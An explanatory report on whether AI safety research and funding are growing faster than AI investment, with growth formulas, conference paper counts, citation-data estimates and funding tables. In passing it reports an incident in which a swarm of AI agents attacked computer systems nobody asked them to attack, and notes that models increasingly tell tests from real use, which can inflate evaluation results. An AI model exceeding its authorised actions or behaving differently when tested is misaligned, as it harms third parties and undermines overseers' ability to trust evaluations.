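# Is AI safety discussion growing faster than AI investment? Measures and evidence

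## What is being compared and how growth is calculated

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misbehaviour, misuse or loss of human oversight. It is a small part of AI work, since companies and universities put most of their effort into making systems more capable, cheaper or more widely useful. Safety work and AI as a whole have both grown quickly since about 2020. Researchers, executives and policymakers disagree about whether safety is growing faster or slower than the rest of AI, and some doubt that counting papers, staff or dollars can answer the question.

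The question matters because if safety effort grows more slowly than AI itself, protections may arrive after the systems that needed them. Other technologies offer some precedent. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) cites a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. It also gives the example of the internet, whose early designers often left security out of its protocols, causing problems that users still face.

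In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He argued this because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the danger. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the argument into five principles for legislation. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agreed that safety is behind but differed on how far, replying that getting the risk very small would take many years of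 slower progress.

Governments face the same problem of timing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to those risks.

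### Safety work and capabilities work

Any claim about the growth of AI safety depends on how safety is defined. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the term a "fuzzy catch-all". Some people use it for preventing any harmful consequence of AI. Others use it mainly or only for preventing catastrophic harms from future systems, a view that *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the Catastrophic Conception. A hiring tool that discriminates against some applicants is a safety problem under the broad definition but not under the catastrophic one. The scope can also change within a single series of publications. The 2026 edition of the international report left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. People who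 count safety papers also use different definitions, so their totals differ.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes capabilities as the range of tasks an AI system can perform and how well it performs them. Capabilities work, then, is research and engineering meant to make AI systems more capable rather than safer.

However, a lot of work improves both safety and capabilities. One example is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Developers can use it to steer a model away from harmful behaviour. But users also prefer smarter models, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out, so training on their preferences across summarising, question-answering and coding tends to make the model more capable too.

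Robustness research deals with systems that work well in general but fail in particular circumstances, such as when an attacker has altered an image to fool them. In this area, work on general capabilities often improves safety too. Pretraining, which means first training a model on a large and general body of data, makes models more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika note that it also improves several measures of robustness, so a team with no interest in safety would have produced that gain anyway.

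Interpretability researchers try to turn the millions or billions of numbers inside a model into something a person can understand. When Toner and Acharya searched the scientific literature for this work, they left out "disentanglement" research, which involves training models whose internal structure maps more clearly onto the real world. Disentanglement helps interpretability, so including it would also have been reasonable, but researchers often pursue it for other reasons.

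Hendrycks and Mazeika propose testing such cases by measuring a new method's effect on a safety metric and, separately, on general capabilities such as accuracy or reasoning. If only the safety metric improves, the method has clearly improved safety relative to capabilities. If both improve, the effect on overall safety is uncertain, because a more capable system can be more careful or more dangerous. Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike anything in the training data. It tends to improve as image classifiers become more accurate, so part of the progress happens without work aimed at it, but some methods improve it with little effect on accuracy.

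The test is useful against the practice that *Safetywashing* (2024) describes, presenting general capability gains as progress on safety. It is harder to say whether safety researchers should avoid capability gains altogether, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend for cautious researchers. To the objection that some safety problems can only be studied with more advanced models, they replied that plenty of neglected problems don't require them. Amodei's essay of September 2026 gives the objection more weight. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weaker models of that time, whereas they can learn a great deal from current ones. If he is right, some capabilities work had to come before useful safety work, and cleanly separating the two would misdescribe how the field advanced.

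### Five quantities that people confuse

"Safety is growing" can be a statement about any of these:

- public discussion, meaning talk about AI safety in news, searches, legislatures, company filings, open letters and forums, as distinct from research
- money for safety
- people working on safety, ideally in full-time equivalents, so that two half-time workers make one
- published safety research
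- actual reduction of failures in AI systems

Growth in one item on the list may not lead to progress in the next: more talk may not bring more money, more money may not pay for more people, more people may not write more papers, and more papers may not make systems fail less. An accident may be in the newspapers for a month without changing anyone's budget. A budget may double without adding staff if the extra money goes to higher salaries or more computing time. Safety staff inside a company may build safeguards for its products and publish nothing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

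The number of safety papers can also grow faster than the organisations that specialise in safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which counts papers at three large machine-learning conferences, also checks each safety paper for links to known safety organisations and funders. It found links for 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026. The 2019 share rests on only nine papers, and the search covered a fixed list of organisations and missed around 10% of affiliations, by the paper's own estimate. Missed affiliations at that rate are too few to explain a fall from more than half to about a sixth. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations, so tracking only those organisations' staff or grants would have missed it.

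The last link, from research to fewer failures, matters most and is the hardest to observe. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a property of an AI system, its tendency to avoid causing unintended harm. This is different from the effort people put into the system. The 2026 international report describes partial progress. Harmful answers have become harder to extract from models, but users can still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Developers can lower the rate of errors such as invented facts, though not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so better test results may overstate the improvement in practice.

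Hendrycks and Mazeika use a scale for reliability that makes the size of such improvements concrete. If a system succeeds with probability $p$, it has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

Reliability can be measured in "nines". A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99% of the time has two. Each extra nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. If a system gains one nine while people use it ten times as often, the number of failures stays the same. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the time of the 2026 report, so the number of failures can hold steady or rise even as failure rates fall.

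### Growth rates, shares and gaps

The annual growth rate is the constant yearly percentage increase that would take a series from its first value to its last:

$$g = \left(\frac{\text{last}}{\text{first}}\right)^{1/\text{years}} - 1$$

"Years" here means the time between the two values, so a series from 2020 to 2025 covers five years. The doubling time is $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$, the time a series growing at rate $g$ takes to double.

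The safety share is the number of safety items divided by all AI items of the same kind, such as papers, staff or dollars. If safety grows at rate $g_s$ and the whole at rate $g_w$, then each year the share changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1+g_s}{1+g_w}$$

This is greater than one only when $g_s$ is greater than $g_w$, so a share rises only when the part grows faster than the whole.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose safety work grows from 1 unit to 4 over four years, while all AI work, including safety, grows from 100 to 200.

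| | Start | After four years | Annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 4 | 41% |
| All AI | 100 | 200 | 19% |
| Safety share | 1% | 2% | 19% |
| Absolute gap | 99 | 196 | 19% |

Safety work doubles every two years and all AI work every four. After four years, safety's share of AI work has doubled, so safety is catching up by that measure. The absolute gap, meaning all AI work minus the safety part, has almost doubled too, so by that measure safety is falling behind. If both growth rates somehow held, the gap would keep widening for about 23 years in total, until safety made up half of all AI work.

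Which measure deserves more weight depends on how safety work protects people, and calculating growth rates can't settle that. If every new system needs its own tests and safeguards, safety work has to keep pace with the amount of AI, and the share is the natural measure. If developers can copy one good safeguard into thousands of systems with little extra work, a small share might be enough. The need for safety work may also grow faster than AI activity, because more capable systems are harder to oversee, and then even a rising share could be too low.

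Real data show a pattern similar to the invented example. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, growth of about 107% a year. The conferences also grew by about 24% a year, so Silva reports safety papers as a share of all papers to separate the two trends. That share rose 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%, while the number of safety papers rose 38-fold. Over the same period, the number of other papers rose from 6,912 to 18,878.

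The starting year also matters, because the formula uses only the first and last values. Silva's count of safety papers grew by about 68% a year from 2020 to 2023 and by about 183% a year from 2023 to 2025, so quoting either figure without its dates misrepresents the whole period. Small starting values make this worse, because a dozen more or fewer papers than the initial 34 would noticeably change the growth rate.

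### Yearly flows and accumulated stocks

A flow is an amount per period, such as the number of papers researchers publish or the money a company spends in a year. A stock is the amount that has built up by a given date, such as all the papers published so far, the data centres now standing or the people now employed. Capital expenditure, the money companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is a flow that adds to a stock.

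The flow (the yearly amount) and the stock (the running total) can grow at very different rates. If a funder gives $10 million to safety research every year for five years, its flow does not grow, but its stock rises from $10 million to $50 million. In a fast-growing field, the share of the stock also lags behind the share of the flow. Safety papers made up 6.4% of the papers in Silva's dataset for 2025 but only 3.1% of those from 2020 to 2025, because most of the earlier papers date from years when safety research was rare.

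A fair comparison therefore compares flows with flows or stocks with stocks. Dividing all the safety grants of the past decade by one year of AI investment would overstate safety funding's relative size, and dividing one year of grants by the cost of every data centre ever built would understate it. Stocks also lose value over time, as chips wear out or become obsolete. Safety research can become outdated too, since some problems fade and new ones emerge as models become more capable.

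People who have looked at these measures hold three main views. Some think safety is catching up because it makes up a growing share of AI research. Others think investment in AI is outpacing safety because the money going into more capable systems is much larger and still rising fast. A third group thinks volume is poor evidence either way, because more papers, staff or discussion don't necessarily make AI systems fail less often.

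## The view that safety research is catching up

The case that safety is catching up rests mainly on research papers. In machine learning, the leading conferences play the role that journals do in other sciences, and three of the largest accept only 20 to 30% of submissions. If safety papers make up a growing share of accepted papers, safety research is growing faster than the rest of the field, and reviewers from across the field are accepting it.

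### Safety papers at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the paper count mentioned earlier, covers 55,794 papers: everything that two conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that a third, NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on frontier systems (the most capable ones) and on misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend
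- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The language model assigned each paper to exactly one class, so a study of a biased hiring tool counts under ethics and fairness, not safety. It classified 2,328 papers as safety, 4.2% of the total. It then sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to each paper on a seven-point scale.

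| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place, so 999 is too low for a full year and would give a misleading growth rate. The 8.3% share is more reliable because the three conferences have had similar safety shares.

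From 2019 to 2025, the last complete year, safety papers grew by about 109% a year and all accepted papers by about 29%. The safety rate is unreliable because there were only nine safety papers in 2019, but from 2020, when there were 26, they still grew by about 96% a year, against 27% for all papers. In Silva's count of ten conferences, safety papers grew by 107% a year and all papers by 24% over the same five years, and the safety share in 2025 was 6.4%, close to the 6.1% here. The two counts probably share some papers, but their agreement still makes it less likely that the result comes from an unusual choice of conferences.

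Most of the rise is recent. The share was only 1.5% in 2023 and has since gained roughly two percentage points a year. Between 2023 and 2025, the yearly total across the three conferences grew by 5,630 papers, and safety papers made up about 11% of that increase. The share's relative growth has already slowed, from 2.7-fold in 2024 to 1.5-fold in 2025 and 1.4-fold in 2026. Extending the average growth rate of the whole period would therefore give a higher forecast than extending the last three years in a straight line.

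Two subfields account for nearly half of the safety papers: 657 are on interpretability and 457 are on alignment training (training models to behave as their developers intend). Another 298 are on adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to make a model fail), 286 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), 199 on safeguards, and 164 on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check).

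There are far fewer papers on some of the topics that people worried about catastrophic harm care about most: 55 on testing for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, and 9 on control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers. But the mix of topics has been changing. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on scheming, monitoring and dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing.

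Most of the growth comes from outside the specialised safety organisations. About a sixth of the 2026 safety papers were linked to a tracked organisation or funder, compared with about a third in earlier years. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest philanthropic funder in the data, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers across all years, compared with 10 for the next largest, the Long-Term Future Fund.

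This supports the catching-up view, because growth that doesn't depend on a few donors would probably survive if one of them left. But researchers with no tie to the safety community may pick these topics because language models are popular, and some of their work may have little to do with serious harm. The people who made the count considered scoring each paper for its relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models judge this badly and that people sometimes disagree.

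The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. This could bias the trend in either direction. If researchers who used to post their results online now submit them to conferences, the conference share rises without anyone doing more research. But if informal work has grown even faster than conference papers, the table understates the growth of the field. The researchers recommend reading their figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, which seems to me the most the table can support.

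### A wider category with a flat share

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI, suggests the opposite. It tracks responsible AI, a category that combines security and safety with privacy, fairness, and transparency and explainability. Stanford HAI used keywords to find papers in this category at four general AI conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI) and two that specialise in the ethics and fairness of AI (AIES and FAccT). More than half of the papers at AIES and FAccT fall in the category.

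The search found 329 responsible AI papers in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025, an increase of about 29% a year. The number of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS grew at the same rate over those years, so on this measure responsible AI only kept pace. Its share in 2025 was between 7.6% and 8% at each of the four general conferences, and Stanford HAI describes the proportion as flat since 2019.

"Flat" describes the share only loosely. At AAAI, it fell from around 13% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. The total number of responsible AI papers rose by 19% in 2025, while the number of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose by 38%, so the share at general conferences probably fell that year.

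The figures for security and safety alone are more favourable to the catching-up view, at least recently:

| Period | Security and safety papers, six conferences | Annual growth | Growth of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | 162 to 276 | 14% | 25% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 276 to 641 | 52% | 36% |

Security and safety lost ground until 2023 and gained it afterwards. Nearly all of the gain came in 2024, when the number of papers rose by 89%. In 2025 it rose by 23%, more slowly than the three conferences grew. The jump in this series was real, but it was much smaller than the one in the three-conference count and may not have lasted.

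### Why two shares near 8% show opposite trends

The two counts now give almost the same percentage, but they measure different things. Frontier safety made up 8.3% of papers at two conferences in 2026, up from 0.3% in 2019. Responsible AI made up about 8% of papers at four conferences in 2025, but it was already at about 8% in 2019 because researchers were publishing plenty of work on fairness, privacy, explainability and attacks on models.

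A broad category can keep a steady share of papers while its contents change. Suppose that 8 of every 100 papers are on responsible AI in each of two years, but the number of those on frontier safety rises from almost none to 5. It is then correct both that the share on responsible AI is flat and that the share on frontier safety rises sharply.

However, the difference in scope can't be the whole explanation. If responsible AI made up a little under 8% of the papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025, that was about 950 papers. The three-conference count found 744 safety papers there that year. If Stanford HAI's keywords had matched all 744, only about 200 papers would be left for the rest of the category. Yet across the six conferences, there were 462 matches for fairness, 405 for explainability and transparency, and 248 for privacy. A paper can match more than one topic, and some of the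 matches came from AIES and FAccT, but 200 still looks too few.

More likely, the keyword search misses a good deal of recent safety work. An abstract about jailbreaks or deceptive models may use none of the established terms for responsible AI, but a language model would still identify the subject. The flat 8% is therefore better evidence about responsible AI as a whole, where fairness and privacy matter as much as safety, and it gives little support to the view that this wider category is catching up. I would not treat it as evidence that frontier safety research has stagnated.

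### Safety in the wider research literature

Conferences publish only a small part of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project linked to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers far more. ETO's *Documentation* for its main dataset describes a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles on all subjects, including preprints and working papers.

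ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. This definition includes robustness, explainability, alignment and unwanted bias, but excludes most work on privacy and public policy. ETO would usually count a paper on explaining a medical scanner's decisions as safety research, while the three-conference count has a separate class for explainability.

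Earlier estimates of safety's share of AI research were low. In a 2022 study of groups of papers that cite one another, Toner and Acharya found eight groups with a lot of safety research. These contained 15,197 papers, compared with more than 1.9 million in groups that were mostly about AI. They concluded that safety might be less than 1% of AI research.

ETO then trained a model to identify individual safety articles. In 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers published about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, with growth of 315% over the period. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000 and the growth at 312%. Both estimated that safety made up 2% of AI research. The increase from under 1% to 2% mostly reflects the change in method, since the studies cover overlapping years.

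The share stayed at 2% partly because it covers six years of articles added together, so it responds slowly to recent growth. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research as a whole grew 121% from 2017 to 2022. Safety articles multiplied by 4.15 over that period while AI articles multiplied by 2.21, so safety's share of a single year's output rose about 1.9-fold in five years. Rounding also hides some of the change, because 30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million AI articles is 2.5%.

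In 2026, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* updated the data to cover 2019 to 2024. The new country tables allow a newer estimate of safety's share of AI research. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. For AI as a whole, it lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million. Safety would then be about 3% of AI research, or between 2.9% and 3.2% allowing for rounding in ETO's percentages.

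The same tables allow a comparison of growth in the nine countries that appear in both:

| Country | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in all AI articles, 2019–2024 | Safety's yearly share multiplied by | Safety share, all six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | 1.2 | 4.5% |
| China | 365% | 119% | 2.1 | 1.5% |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | 5.1 | 1.2% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% | 1.5 | 3.2% |
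| Germany | 139% | 43% | 1.7 | 3.9% |
| Canada | 137% | 43% | 1.7 | 3.4% |
| Italy | 176% | 70% | 1.6 | 2.5% |
| France | 109% | 11% | 1.9 | 2.9% |
| Japan | 130% | 14% | 2.0 | 1.6% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research in all nine countries. Safety's share of AI articles worldwide stays low partly because China and India, which have the smallest safety shares in the table, publish about a third of all AI articles. The United States has the largest safety share but the smallest relative gain.

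Safety articles also attract more attention than their number suggests. In the 2018 to 2023 data, ETO found an average of 28 citations per safety article and 16 per AI article.

ETO's figures support the catching-up view in that safety research is growing faster than AI research overall, but safety research is still small. The comparison also depends heavily on which AI research is counted. Worldwide research on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, grew by 886% from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO. That is faster than safety research grew in any country in the table except India. If the safety work that matters is work on language models, then outgrowing AI research as a whole, which includes a great deal of robotics and medical imaging, is a fairly easy test.

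ETO's numbers are rough estimates, as its published account of the method shows. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles and agreed 75% of the time. The finished model had a precision of 73.1%, so about a quarter of the articles it flagged were not about safety by the staff's judgement. Its recall was 79.8%, so it missed about a fifth of the articles the staff considered safety. These errors partly cancel in a total, but false positives distort the total more in a large collection where safety articles are rare. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the tool that presents these figures, states that the tool covers only public research with an English title or abstract, so the figures for China need particular care.

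### Could relabelling explain the growth?

Part of the rise might come from relabelling. Researchers could be doing the same work as before and describing it in safety terms, or a classifier could be labelling new papers as safety research but not similar older ones.

Semafor reported in 2024 that the term "AI safety" had expanded from existential risks to include problems such as bias, which annoyed some people in the field. Work can also count as safety research even if the researchers didn't intend it that way. Toner and Acharya counted research on learning goals from human behaviour as safety research, but noticed that much of it seemed to come from people who wanted robots to respond better to individual users. A researcher in that area could describe the same project as safety or robotics, depending on the audience.

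The three-conference count and ETO's estimates each apply one definition of "AI safety" to every year, so a change in what people mean by the term doesn't affect them directly. It could still affect them indirectly, because both classifiers use titles and abstracts, where authors tend to describe their work in fashionable terms. A 2019 abstract about learning from human preferences and a 2025 abstract that calls much the same method "alignment" could be classified differently.

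Another problem is that ETO's model may have created some of the growth it measured. Its developers trained it with 83 rules of thumb. According to ETO, 69 of these matched keywords, text patterns or time intervals, using fields that included the year of publication. The model would have added to the growth if the date rules made recent articles more likely to count as safety articles.

The clearest sign that the boundary of "safety" has shifted is that the three-conference count includes only nine safety papers from 2019. Research on adversarial examples, such as images altered to fool a classifier, was already active by then. Toner and Acharya date the rapid growth of robustness research to around 2017, and Stanford HAI counted 162 security and safety papers in 2019 using keywords. The language model used for the three-conference count must have classified most robustness papers from that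 time as something else, probably reliability. A later paper on attacking a chatbot is much more likely to be counted as safety, even if the same people wrote it using similar methods.

If the older robustness work counts as safety research, the number of safety papers would have grown from 162 in 2019 to 744 in 2025. That is about 29% a year, the same rate as the three conferences, so safety's share would not have risen. The calculation is crude, because the 162 papers come from six conferences and were counted by a different method. But it shows that the steep rise depends on excluding the older robustness work. There is a reasonable argument for excluding it, since a chatbot that helps someone build a weapon is a more serious danger than a classifier that mistakes a dog for an ostrich.

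Other topics give mixed evidence on whether researchers are relabeling existing work as safety. In Stanford HAI's data, fairness papers rose from 212 in 2023 to 462 in 2025, faster than the three conferences grew, which is evidence against researchers renaming fairness work as safety. Transparency and explainability papers barely increased, from 393 to 405. Interpretability became the largest safety subfield in the three-conference count during the same period, so some researchers may have started calling their explainability work interpretability. They may also have moved from explaining single predictions to studying how language models work internally. The totals can't distinguish a change in label from a change in research topic.

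The subfields give a rough limit on the effect of relabelling. Suppose every paper on interpretability, alignment training and adversarial robustness is old work under a new name. Those papers make up 61% of safety papers across all years. Removing the same proportion from 2026 leaves about 390 safety papers, or 3.3% of all papers that year, still ten times the share that all safety papers had in 2019. Removing red-teaming as well, on the grounds that it descends from adversarial attacks, leaves about 2.3%, or seven times the 2019 share.

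I think these assumptions are too harsh, because many papers in the excluded subfields are about problems that nobody could have studied in 2019. The remaining papers are mostly about safeguards, oversight, monitoring and dangerous capabilities, and much of that work concerns systems that did not exist then. Relabelling could therefore account for a large part of the 25-fold rise, but probably not all of it. The growth in research on the dangers of advanced models looks real, but it is much less clear that robustness, security and safety research as a whole has grown faster than the rest of AI.

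## The view that investment is outrunning safety work

Paper counts don't measure spending, which is where safety looks weakest. Investment in AI companies more than doubled from 2024 to 2025. In 2026, four technology companies plan to spend over $700 billion on data centres, chips and other equipment, while the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety expects to commit a little over $1 billion. People who think safety is falling behind usually start from this gap. The gap is huge on any definition, but its implications for safety work depend on what each sum includes and what it buys.

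### What investors put into AI companies

Stanford HAI takes its figures for corporate AI investment from the data company Quid. The total combines private investment (such as venture capital), mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, and public offerings of shares.

| Year | Corporate AI investment | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $103.27 billion | |
| 2021 | $360.73 billion | +249% |
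| 2023 | $201 billion | −44% |
| 2024 | $253.02 billion | +26% |
| 2025 | $581.69 billion | +130% |

The view that investment is outrunning safety work depends heavily on 2025, when investment more than doubled. In 2023, investment was shrinking while safety papers multiplied, and in 2024 it was still 30% below its 2021 level.

Not all of this money pays for new work. Mergers and acquisitions came to $214.44 billion in 2025, or 37% of the total, and an acquisition mainly changes who owns a company. When OpenAI bought the hardware start-up IO for $6.5 billion, the payment went to IO's owners and didn't by itself fund any research. Private investment, a better measure of new money, rose 127.5% to $344.66 billion in 2025, so leaving out acquisitions hardly changes the growth rate.

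A few large deals can also change the annual investment figures substantially. Only 28 of the 5,505 private investments in 2025 exceeded $1 billion, and one of them, OpenAI's $40 billion round, equals about 12% of the year's private total.

The series covers money flowing into AI companies from outside, so it leaves out what a company like Google spends on AI from its own revenue. It also leaves out Chinese government guidance funds, which are state investment funds with financial and strategic aims. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The omission matters a lot for China, because private investment in Chinese AI was only $12.4 billion in 2025.

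Adjusting for inflation is another problem. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* explains that there is no price index for the specific things AI investment buys. The site instead adjusts the series with US consumer prices, which shows what else people could have bought with the money but not how much computing or research it paid for.

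### What technology companies spend on equipment

Capital expenditure covers much of what the investment series leaves out. In Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, the four largest spenders have the following plans for 2026:

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
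| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than in the same months of 2025. Their spending plans have stopped rising for now. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount.

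The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) gives a slightly higher total and describes all of it as AI spending. This overstates AI spending, because the budgets are for whole companies, and Amazon's also covers equipment for its retail warehouses. AI accounts for most of the recent increase, but none of the four totals covers only AI.

Adding capital expenditure to corporate AI investment would count some money twice. Suppose an AI start-up raises $1 billion from investors and spends it on renting computers from Amazon, which uses the income to buy chips. The money appears in the investment series when the start-up raises it and again in capital expenditure when Amazon buys the chips. The overlap is probably large, because computing is one of the main things AI companies buy. OpenAI alone has signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with the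 cloud provider Oracle, according to Stanford HAI.

The timing also differs. A company may raise money in one year and spend it over the next three, whereas capital expenditure records the purchase of equipment that will run for years.

### What philanthropists and governments give to safety

Safety funding started from almost nothing. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and loosely forecast $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014, two organisations did nearly all the work, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The totals cover groups explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and include a rough allowance for researchers inside companies. They exclude people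 who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons.

Today one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives far more than the whole field spent then. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025.

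The grant platform Manifund lists the other main philanthropic funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. The table below uses Coefficient's own figures for Coefficient and Manifund's figures for the other funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Its own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | An estimate; no list of grants yet |
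| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | up to $100M | Its own plan for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100M | A target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Mostly published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communication to Manifund |
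| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's figure |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M | Various |
| Sum | about $508M | about $1.85B | |

The 2026 total is uncertain because the figures for the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis are estimates or targets. Without those four, it falls to about $1.2 billion. Some money also appears in more than one row because funders give to each other, although Manifund thinks this makes little difference overall.

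These rows also include some funding for work other than AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants, found that 86% of the money went to AI. The OpenAI Foundation's AI programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of models.

Even Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding for 2025 can be counted in several ways. Manifund found $324.3 million in the public database for its main AI fund, and reached $409 million by adding grants from a second fund for catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion in giving for the year, but that total covers every cause it supports, including global health and farm animal welfare.

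A more serious difficulty is that commitments can cover several years of spending. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. Together they add about $138 million to commitments but only about $58 million a year to spending. The 2017 count avoided this problem by trying to record money when organisations spent it. Today's commitments therefore overstate how much safety work is happening now, especially in a year when the largest funder is making unusually big grants.

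The money also comes from few people. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the funding in the table in both years, and its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to give $5–6 million a year in small grants, gave $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026.

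Government funding is smaller and grows in steps. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and funds research on their risks. In October 2025, the department responsible for it planned a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. If the institute spread that over the three financial years from 2027/28, its annual budget would rise to £100 million.

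techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade association, puts the whole AI security package at over £415 million. Most of the rest goes to defences against biological threats and cyberattacks, including new systems that use AI. That may protect people from misuse, but little of it would show up in a count of research on whether AI systems themselves are safe.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise funding for it. Authorisation only permits the spending, so even if the bill passes, Congress will still have to approve the money separately.

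### What the ratios include

Dividing AI money by safety money gives very different answers depending on the year and the kind of money.

| Year | Safety money | AI money | AI dollars per safety dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75M, spending | $19.0B, corporate AI investment | 10,900 |
| 2016 | $6.56M, spending | $33.8B, corporate AI investment | 5,200 |
| 2025 | $508M, philanthropic giving | $581.7B, corporate AI investment | 1,100 |
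| 2026 | $1.2–1.85B, expected philanthropic giving | $720–740B, planned capital expenditure | 390–620 |

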